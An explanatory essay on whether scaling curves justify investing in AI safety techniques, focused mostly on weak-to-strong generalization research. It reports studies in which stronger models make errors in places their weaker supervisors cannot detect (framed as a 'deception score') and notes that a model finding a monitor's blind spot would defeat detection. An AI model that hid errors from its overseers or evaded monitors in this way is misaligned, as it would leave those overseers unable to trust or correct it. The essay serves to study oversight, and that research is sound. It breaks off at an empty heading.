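# Scaling Curves as Grounds for Investing in AI Safety Techniques

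## How a scaling curve becomes an argument for investment

A scaling curve plots performance against a resource, such as model size or the computing power used in training. When the points fall close to a simple line, researchers fit a formula to them, called a scaling law, and use it to predict performance with more of that resource. Developers of language models have used scaling laws since 2020 to plan their training runs and justify the cost. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, have since drawn similar curves for their own techniques, and some have used them to argue that a technique deserves more people and computing power. Three of these curves have attracted enough later work to judge that argument. They concern weak-to-strong generalization (a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels), sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite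 a model's internal state as a combination of a few active units), and debate (two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge).

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The model is usually scored by its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Fine-tuning is later training on chosen examples, which adapts the model to a task or shapes its behavior. While processing text, the model also computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and much safety research is an attempt to infer from them what the model represents.

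### The formula, and why it persuaded people to spend

Most scaling laws have the form

y = a·x^(−b) + e

Here y is the metric, usually an error, and x is the resource. The constant a sets the starting level and b the rate of improvement. The last term, e, is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however large x gets. Subtracting e and taking logarithms gives log(y − e) = log a − b·log x, a straight line with slope −b. Doubling x multiplies the reducible part of the error by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. So a researcher can find the slope from small, cheap runs and extend the line to predict the results of expensive ones.

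In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed how well this could work. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting the tables that store the vocabulary) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell in a nearly straight line against model size, data and computing power, and they could fit it without the constant term e. The exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The exponent for computing power was 0.050. At that rate, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

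Those were poor returns by most standards, but they were dependable. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered within a wide range, so a developer could forecast the loss from the budget alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known demonstration. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI fitted a law with an irreducible-loss term to smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The law predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI also forecast the pass rate on a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. The forecast was good for most of the remaining problems, but GPT-4 fell short of it on the easiest group.

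Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, wrote that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in larger models. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) says the laws allow a team to propose a training project costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident that it will succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many developers and investors now use the laws as guidance, but warns that the laws predict technical metrics, which may not translate into value for users. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although the model's technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

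OpenAI was able to find out whether a lower loss was worth paying for, because developers learn this fairly quickly from customers and benchmarks. A safety technique is valuable if it prevents failures, but those failures may be rare or years away. A funder who relies on the technique's scaling curve therefore has to assume, with less evidence, that improvement on the curve is worth paying for.

### The argument in five premises

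Written out, the argument for putting more resources into a safety technique runs as follows.

1. The metric improved smoothly over the range that researchers measured.
2. The trend continues to the scale that matters.
3. At that scale the metric tracks safety value, meaning how much the technique helps to prevent or detect harmful behaviour in real use.
4. The technique beats its baselines, the simpler or cheaper methods that could do the same job.
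5. Further resources will therefore buy safety.

The last line is the conclusion, but it adds the assumption that a funder's money can move the technique along the horizontal axis.

### Smoothness and extrapolation

Smoothness is a harder premise to establish than it looks on a plot, because a law can appear or disappear depending on how carefully researchers tuned the model behind each point. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models under many settings of their hyperparameters, the choices such as learning rate that a researcher makes before training. They saw no law with 4 settings per model size, and 16 were still too few. A rough law appeared at 64, and an accurate one at 256. Small models were also more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1%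 at 134 million. A lightly tuned study will therefore tend to make large models look too good relative to small ones, and its fitted line may be too steep. Good evidence for smoothness comes from a study that covers a wide range of sizes, takes equal care at each, and keeps the largest model out of the fit.

Extrapolation is harder, because very different laws can agree over the range where there are data. For example, two invented laws for the same loss, 3·x^(−0.05), which has no irreducible loss, and 1.21·x^(−0.154) + 1.79, never differ by more than 0.04 between x = 1 and x = 100. At x = 1,000,000, the first gives 1.50 and the second gives 1.93, and no budget would bring the second below 1.79. The exponents are realistic. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all fits of language-model loss without an irreducible term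 give an exponent for computing power of about 0.05, while a fit with one gives about 0.154.

The data also don't determine e very precisely. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but the estimates of e varied widely. This matters most when comparing two methods. They compared two language model designs that differ in where a normalization step sits, and one scaled better over the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate e for each design, the curves predicted that the other design would overtake it at some larger size, but with a single shared e, the better design kept its lead. The forecast of which design would do better at scale therefore depended on whether the two had the same e, which the experiments could not test.

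Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory of when to trust their scaling laws, and that two of the laws contradicted each other if extended far enough. The law for computing power eventually gives a lower loss than the law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. They also advised spending most of a growing budget on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers who followed the earlier advice had under-trained their early large models.

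The best way to support a trend is to record a forecast in advance and then check it at the target scale, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss. For a technique meant to control future systems, that check isn't possible until those systems exist. The best substitute in the meantime is to forecast results for the largest existing models from much smaller ones, but the extrapolation from there to future systems is still a guess.

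### When a smooth metric stands for an abrupt outcome

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability p^100.

| Reliability per step | Error per step | All 100 steps succeed | Longest job with at least even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
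| 99% | 1% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 90% | 692 steps |

If the error per step is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget, cutting it from 5% to 1% takes 25 times the budget, and cutting it from 5% to 0.1% takes 2,500 times. The error rate follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, but success at the job stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs to 90%. Someone who watched only the error rate would have no warning of the climb and no reason to suspect how little the earlier drop from 10% to 5% had achieved.

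*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws the optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic that once a model is highly reliable at each step, seemingly tiny gains in reliability greatly increase the length of task it can finish. It also reports that real models differ from this simplified case, because their accuracy per step changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

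For safety the arithmetic cuts two ways. Imagine a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions. Over 100 attempts it will miss at least one 63% of the time, and if a single miss is a disaster, that is a bad monitor. But if the developer withdraws the model at the first detection, and no single action does much damage, then a monitor that catches only 5% of actions will have caught at least one in 100 attempts with a probability above 99%. The same detection rate is hopeless for one purpose and ample for the other. (Both figures assume that misses are independent. A model that had found the monitor's blind spot would break that assumption.)

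Real language models show such abrupt changes. In an example from Ganguli and colleagues, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, a model with 13 billion managed 8% and one with 175 billion reached 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps to the researcher's choice of metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, but a metric that gives partial credit may rise smoothly on the same outputs.

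That would make the jumps easier to predict, but the smooth metric still wouldn't be the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection for multiple-choice tests. The probability of the correct option can rise smoothly on almost every task, but the test is supposed to measure whether the model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. The paper also objects to the Brier score, another continuous metric, because models can give the same probabilities whatever the question. For example, on four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that always puts 25% on each option gets a Brier score of 0.75, while one that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, where lower is better. The first model's score is half the second's, even though neither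 model's probabilities depend on the question. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps but not all, since some also appear in continuous metrics.

A smooth fall in loss does not reliably bring smooth progress on tasks people care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed only noise or no trend. Measuring the loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Performance on one question-answering test scaled smoothly in one laboratory's set-up but erratically in another's.

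*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this irregularity to how researchers pose the questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when models answered with a letter. It explained 61% when the evaluation scored the full text of each option along with its letter, and the best accuracy barely changed (81.3% against 82.0%). This is a good answer to the pessimists when the goal is prediction. It also means that evaluators can get a smoother curve by changing the format, so smoothness alone is weak evidence that the metric tracks anything beyond the test. Stronger evidence would come from a study that measures both the metric and the intended outcome on the same models, at several scales, and finds that they move together. A study that found the metric still improving after the outcome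 had stalled would show that the metric no longer tracks the outcome.

### What an average hides

Most curves plot an average over many tasks. If nine tasks improve by 5 points each and a tenth gets worse by 20, the average still rises by 2.5 points. That may be a fair trade for a general-purpose product, but the tenth task may be the reason for having a safety technique.

Held and colleagues built a tool for finding such cases. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, and compared how fast the error fell on different kinds of test material. If two errors each follow a power law in computing power F, their ratio does too:

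G(F) = γ·F^(Δβ)

Here γ is the initial disparity between the group of interest and the reference group, and Δβ is the reference group's exponent minus the other group's. The gap closes with scale if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects closed. In one of the text collections, the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61, while the loss on science and mathematics fell from 2.45 to 1.56. Every variety of English also improved in absolute terms, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. In one collection, Nigerian English began slightly ahead of Singaporean English and ended about three points behind it, so a researcher who had measured only the small models would have chosen the wrong group to help.

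They also measured how much probability the models gave to agreeing with statements that express risky tendencies. Agreement with statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication rose with computing power, while agreement with statements about scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell. A single averaged "risk" curve would have hidden this difference. The result should be treated with caution because the models were small and not fine-tuned, and agreeing with a statement is very different from acting on it. Still, researchers testing safety techniques should also plot each kind of failure separately before relying on the total.

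### Baselines and what money can buy

A technique can follow a perfect power law and still be a poor investment if something simpler works well enough. A fair comparison gives the simpler baseline the same data and tuning effort, and counts all the resources both use. It also tests both at more than one scale, because the baseline's performance changes with scale too.

Suppose a new technique makes twice as many errors as its baseline today, but its exponent is larger by 0.1. The ratio formula implies that the technique will match the baseline once the resource has grown by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. A funder may be willing to wait if the resource is computing power and the technique is still cheap, but probably not if the resource is hours of expert labelling. The whole case for waiting depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents, each with its own error.

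The argument for investment also depends on which resource is on the horizontal axis. A safety team can buy some resources, for example by training a larger analysis tool or running it for longer. Others, such as the general ability of the models, grow because developers are competing with each other, and a technique that improves with them will improve whether or not anybody funds it. In that case, a rising curve could even be a reason to spend the money elsewhere. A curve plotted against computing power is also not evidence of what extra researchers would achieve. The strongest evidence that more resources would improve safety would come from a trial in which somebody spent more on the technique and measured how many more failures it prevented.

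### Should safety methods improve with computing power?

Safety techniques that have scaling curves are still desirable, because if the abilities of AI systems grow with computing power and the methods for controlling them do not, the methods fall behind. *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, argues that solutions to AI safety should therefore scale with compute. It presents this as a corollary of the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform methods built on human insight.

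One of its examples is debate, where a longer and deeper exchange should give more confidence that training encourages honesty. Sparse autoencoders are meant to learn the features that matter most for reconstructing a model's activations first, so a larger budget lets them explain more of what remains. Deliberative alignment has a model reason about a written set of rules before it answers, which lets it use more computation to be safe.

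According to the post, a procedure that improves with compute must also be safe in the limit of unlimited resources. The post lists what theorists would have to show to establish this. For sparse autoencoders, one question is which unexplained behaviours remain in the reconstruction error. For deliberative alignment, it is whether the model has learned the rules or only shortcuts that happen to satisfy them. The post cites a related argument by Ren and colleagues (2024) that safety research should focus on problems that scaling does not already solve.

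A commenter asked what was new here, since the field already calls such work "scalable". The reply was that the word means something else in "scalable oversight", the search for methods by which weaker supervisors can check or train more capable systems. Many of those methods do improve with more computing power, but researchers have mostly left that as an unstated hope. A curve shows whether a method turns computing power into safety if the supervisor and the system stay fixed while the method gets more computing power. Testing for scalable oversight requires a different curve, which tracks whether supervision still works as the system gets stronger and the supervisor stays the same.

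## Weak-to-strong generalization: the 2023 curves and later replications

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published curves of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keeping the supervisor the same while the model it trained got stronger. Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely by training it on human judgments of its answers. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but they could not reliably check, say, a million lines of complicated code from a system much more capable than they are. No such system existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

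A large pretrained model has probably already learned most of what a task requires, so even a small model's flawed labels could be enough to indicate which task to do. If so, the large model should end up more accurate than the small one, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization. But the large model might instead copy the small one's mistakes.

### The experiment

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) compares three models on each task. The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, is fine-tuned only on those labels. The third model is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, represents how well the larger model can do the task with good teaching. All three models are scored against correct labels on separate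 test examples.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset. They spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, a factor of ten million. (The paper often refers to a "GPT-2-level" supervisor. That describes its ability, since the actual GPT-2 was not in the series.)

The tasks fell into three groups:

- 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned each into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so guessing scores 50%.
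- Chess puzzles, in which the model has to give the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000.
- Reward modelling for ChatGPT, in which the model predicts which of two answers a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train their assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to what a safety team would want a supervised model to do.

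The team tuned its methods on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets until later. But while developing the methods, it checked the student models against correct labels many times, which nobody could do with a system whose answers people can't judge.

### What performance gap recovered measures

The metric on the vertical axis is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

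PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, and PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor.

Because PGR is a ratio, it depends on the size of the gap as well as on the gain.

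| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| 60% | 65% | 70% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 60% | 65% | 80% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| 78% | 79% | 80% | 1 point | 0.5 |

A 5-point gain gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5 if the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is 10 points, but 0.25 if the gap is 20. When the gap is 2 points, one point of noise moves PGR by 0.5. PGR also rises if the ceiling falls, so a researcher who trained the ceiling model carelessly would report a higher PGR.

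An image-recognition experiment in an appendix of the paper shows that PGR and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The stronger student gained nearly twice as much from the same supervisor, but its PGR was 41.5%, compared with 57.8% for the weaker one. A falling PGR curve therefore does not mean that the students are getting worse. Someone who wants the most accurate model would reasonably choose the stronger student, though PGR is still useful for judging whether a model's abilities are outrunning what its supervisor can draw out.

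PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose a model has to say whether each of 1,000 requests is dangerous, and the supervisor, student and ceiling get 600, 700 and 800 right. The student's 300 errors might all be harmless requests that it flagged by mistake, or they might include every request for help with a weapon. PGR is 0.5 either way. The paper's chess results show a mild version of this problem. Models fine-tuned only on easy puzzles, with correct labels, improved on the average puzzle but did no better on hard ones than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. If human supervision is reliable mainly on easy cases, a safety team would most need the student to improve on the hard ones.

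### Three tasks, three different curves

Burns and colleagues began with what they called naive fine-tuning, which trains the student to match the supervisor's labels. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but the curves differed across the three groups of tasks.

| Task | PGR with naive fine-tuning | Trend as the student grows under a fixed supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
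| 22 language datasets (median) | More than 20% even across very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Low throughout |

The researchers used the same family of models and the same basic procedure for the language datasets, chess and reward modelling, but the trends differed, so no general law relates PGR to model size. A team that had tested only the language datasets would have concluded that stronger systems become easier to supervise as they grow, the opposite of what chess alone would have suggested. Burns and colleagues said they could not explain why the language datasets and reward modelling differed.

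In chess, the students of weak supervisors levelled off while the ceiling kept rising. Some of these students also did worse than the same pretrained model with no fine-tuning. PGR compares a student with its supervisor and its ceiling but not with the pretrained model, so it can be positive even when the supervisor has made the student worse.

Prompting is another simple baseline. On seven of the language tasks, instead of fine-tuning each student, the team put five examples with the supervisor's labels in its prompt. This worked badly for small students, but for the largest ones it matched or beat naive fine-tuning. Much of what these tasks require was therefore already easy to elicit from the largest models.

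### The confidence loss and bootstrapping

When a student model was much stronger than its supervisor, its performance often improved and then declined within the first pass through the training data, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, but identifying that point requires correct labels.

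The researchers' best remedy for the language tasks was to let the student disagree with its supervisor. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. The result is the same as training the student on a blended target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Naive fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.30, but this target is slightly above the student's own 0.80. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns from the supervisor's labels before its own predictions gain influence. The same term also reinforces the student's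 confident mistakes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning, so a laboratory with only small models would have dropped the method. This is an argument for running such experiments at large scale, but it also shows how badly small-scale results can predict large-scale ones. The method also relies on the researchers having balanced the datasets, because its cut-off for rounding adjusts so that half of the examples in each batch count as "yes". The researchers say this mechanism is practical only for classification with few classes.

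Bootstrapping divides the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong student into smaller steps. The supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels new examples for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. In chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, and two intermediate models were enough to keep accuracy rising with student size. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks in preliminary experiments, and it did not help in reward modelling.

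For reward modelling, an extra round of training on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preferences, worked better. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Also stopping training at the best moment would have brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment again required correct labels. None of the methods worked on all three groups of tasks.

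### The case for funding

On the day the paper came out, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for graduate students, academics and other researchers working on the alignment of superhuman AI. In the announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI invited proposals from across the field but said it was especially keen to support research related to the paper. It also released code for the experiments. The paper had twelve authors and was the first from OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed earlier that year.

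The team existed before the result, and the grants arrived with it, so neither is a case of a funder seeing a curve and deciding to fund more work. But OpenAI did present the result as a reason for others to join in. Burns and colleagues were optimistic because simple methods had raised PGR substantially, which meant researchers could now make measurable progress on a problem that had been mostly theoretical. OpenAI did not base its appeal on PGR continuing to rise, and the paper concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

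This argument is more modest than an extrapolation and has better evidence behind it. The evidence supports the assumption that effort can improve the metric, and later work has strengthened that support. In 2026, a project that automated the search for better methods reported a PGR of 0.97. The evidence supports the premise that the metric tracks safety value much more weakly. OpenAI opened its announcement by claiming that a GPT-2-level model could elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities, but that claim rests on the language datasets with the confidence loss. Further down, OpenAI acknowledged that the method still did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

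### Why PGR might be inflated

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the real problem, and either could make their PGR figures too high.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between its experiments and human supervision of future models "imitation saliency." A future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say. When people label examples for it, it may most easily learn to predict their answers, including the wrong ones, instead of giving the right answer. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting smaller language models, and larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. If PGR rose on the language tasks partly because larger students had more difficulty imitating their supervisors, the trend could reverse for models that can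 easily imitate people.

The researchers tested an extreme version of this worry by adding the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, presented as an opinion. This made copying the supervisor trivial, and PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. No real supervisor would print its answer under every question, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. But they show that a PGR of 0.8 can almost disappear even when the models, the questions and the supervisor's accuracy stay the same.

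In another set of tests, the team kept the supervisor's error rate fixed and changed only which examples it got wrong. PGR varied enormously. Students could ignore random mistakes, because these had no pattern to learn, but they quickly learned to repeat mistakes that followed a simple rule, such as "wrong on the longest questions". How far the 2023 curves apply to human supervision therefore depends on whether human mistakes are closer to random or to rule-based. The experiments did not test this, because they had no human supervisors.

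The researchers called the other difference pretraining leakage. The pretraining data included people doing many of these tasks, such as answering science questions on forums, and games between fairly strong chess players. The student had therefore already seen human-level performance, and the labels only had to bring it out. The data would contain no such examples of a superhuman skill, and a model that had acquired one in some other way might be harder to prompt or train into using it. The image experiment with AlexNet tested whether leakage explained the results, because its students had learned from pictures without labels. They still recovered about half the gap, so leakage can't explain the whole effect, though recognizing objects in photographs is very different from judging dangerous code.

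"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" fits no scaling law to its PGR curves, and it lists as an open problem whether anyone can reliably extrapolate this kind of generalization over many orders of magnitude. It also describes what an alignment plan based on the method would have to assume. For example, pretrained models must not already be pursuing hidden goals, and the gap to be bridged may have to be no more than about four orders of magnitude of effective compute.

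### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that makes the role of imitation precise. Their theorem covers tasks in which the model predicts a number and the error is the average squared difference. It says that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to copy it.

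The proof treats each possible labelling of the data as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their labels. Fine-tuning can move the student anywhere within some region. The theorem assumes that this region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and that it contains the truth, though the supervisor may lie outside it. Training on the supervisor's labels moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the squared distance from the student to the supervisor plus the squared distance from the student to the truth. Rearranging this gives the theorem. In the paper's experiments on synthetic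 and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

This is attractive for oversight because anyone can measure the misfit without knowing the correct answers. But the guarantee assumes that the student could represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version that relaxes this assumption, but its guarantee weakens as the student's best possible approximation gets further from the truth. A student may disagree with its supervisor because it is more accurate or because it is bad at the task, and the misfit alone isn't enough to tell which.

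The theorem also gives a reason to doubt that larger students must do better. If fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer, the region is flat and the inequality becomes an equality, so the gain is exactly the misfit. A student with extra features that the task doesn't need can fit the supervisor's labels more closely, which reduces the misfit and therefore the gain. Burns and colleagues had observed something very similar when students they built with all of the supervisor's features and more improved little on the supervisor. They also pointed out that with unlimited weakly labelled data, naive fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Adding data, usually the safest way to improve a model, could therefore make the result worse here.

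### Replication with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download. Its supervisor was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and its student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. It scored models by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to be informative. PGR was positive on all of the other 21, so the basic effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

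The group tried to improve on it by letting the student relabel its own training data and start again, by making two further changes to the loss, and by training simple classifiers on the student's activations, either to make predictions directly or to remove or correct suspicious labels. No method helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).

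EleutherAI's result doesn't contradict the 2023 result, as the group noted, because OpenAI's own plots show little benefit from the confidence loss at about this scale. But it doesn't confirm the jump to nearly 80% either. EleutherAI's student used about 256 times the pretraining compute of its supervisor, by the group's rough rule that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. In the original experiment, the factor was as high as ten million. EleutherAI also tested only one pair of model sizes, so it replicated one point on the curve.

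EleutherAI's main conclusion was that anyone using the method on a superhuman model would need a validation set with answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Results varied so much between datasets that a good average did not guarantee a good result on the next task. This is a serious practical objection to using PGR as a guide, because the ceiling in its formula requires correct labels, and researchers can therefore compute it only on tasks where somebody already knows the answers.

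### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, offered an explanation for why the gain differs so much from task to task. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Before training, they measured how similar each pair's mistakes were, using a score of the form

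similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The more similar the supervisor and student were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Some of this came from differences in the accuracy gap between the two models, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for that gap. They conclude that the supervisor passes on knowledge the student lacks as well as drawing out what the student already has. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which must come from its own knowledge. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions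 that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong.

This means that a student could score higher than the strong ceiling. On average, the untrained students scored 75.1%. The supervisors were 4.1 points above that baseline, the trained students 7.4 points and the ceiling models 11.2 points. A student that was right wherever either the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would have been 14.1 points above it. Computed from these averages, PGR is 3.3 / 7.1, or 0.46, with the usual ceiling and 3.3 / 10, or 0.33, with the higher one. Both values come from the same experiment, so a reader who sees only the PGR would not know how much it depends on the choice of ceiling.

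A comparison of 130 published models found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, training one model on another's labels may bring smaller gains. However, the comparison was between models of similar ability from different developers, whereas weak-to-strong training pairs models of very different ability. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Generalization from Small Language Model Failure Modes* (2026) compared the kinds of failure in two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that 7 of the 10 most common kinds were the same for both. The paper treats this overlap as useful because records of a small model's failures can then help a large one. For weak-to-strong training, the overlap is a problem because a student is unlikely to correct a weakness it shares with its supervisor.

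A human supervisor might have less in common with the student than another language model does. That would be a reason to expect larger gains than the 2023 curves show, whereas the worry about imitation is a reason to expect smaller ones. Experiments with human supervisors would help show which matters more. Burns and colleagues suggested using eight- and nine-year-olds to label data for the strongest models.

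More recent work has concentrated on cleaning up the labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) attributes the poor robustness of earlier methods to noise and bias in the weak model's output. It instead generates training text by favouring words that a small model considers more probable after alignment training than before. Models with 3 billion parameters supervised students with 7 and 8 billion, and the students improved on their starting points by about 16.5% on average. The benchmarks used a language model to pick the better of two answers, so the result can't be placed on the 2023 curves. The students were also less than three times the size of their supervisors, which makes the result weak evidence about supervising a far more capable model.

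### Errors that the supervisor cannot see

A student's mistakes matter most for safety when its supervisor would not notice them. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a student makes such mistakes when it has two conflicting goals. A weak model taught the student to prefer harmless answers, while a separate training signal conflicted with that goal. In one version, the signal directly rewarded the student for favouring a harmful answer. In a more realistic version, it rewarded helpfulness.

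The conflict made the student get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The researchers defined the deception score as the fraction of these new errors that occurred in cases where the strong model knew the answer and the supervisor did not. They counted a model as knowing the answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right choice a probability of at least 75%.

In the reward-modelling experiments, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. They rose as the student got stronger and fell as the supervisor got stronger. The same pattern appeared when Yang and colleagues trained models directly on the supervisor's preferences. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model lowered the score somewhat. Training only on labels the supervisor got right with high confidence made no difference.

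"Deception" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. A stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its new errors would involve those things by chance. Yang and colleagues checked for this and found that the score grew faster than the share of things only the student knew, and concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. But the result may have a simpler explanation. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels push the student only weakly towards the right answer, so a competing reward can easily override them. This could happen even if the student had no idea what its supervisor knows. The researchers also found a similar trend without any conflicting goal, but they acknowledged that the supervisor's wrong labels might have caused it and that they could not separate the two explanations.

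Whichever explanation is right, the location of the errors is a problem for a developer, because checking the student's work with the same supervisor would not reveal those errors. In some of these runs the student was still more accurate than its supervisor, so PGR would have been positive.

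## Automated research on performance gap recovered, 2026

A computer can calculate PGR without human judgment, so researchers can automate the search for better weak-to-strong methods. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model as agents. Each agent could propose a method, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next without a person directing it.

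### The experiment

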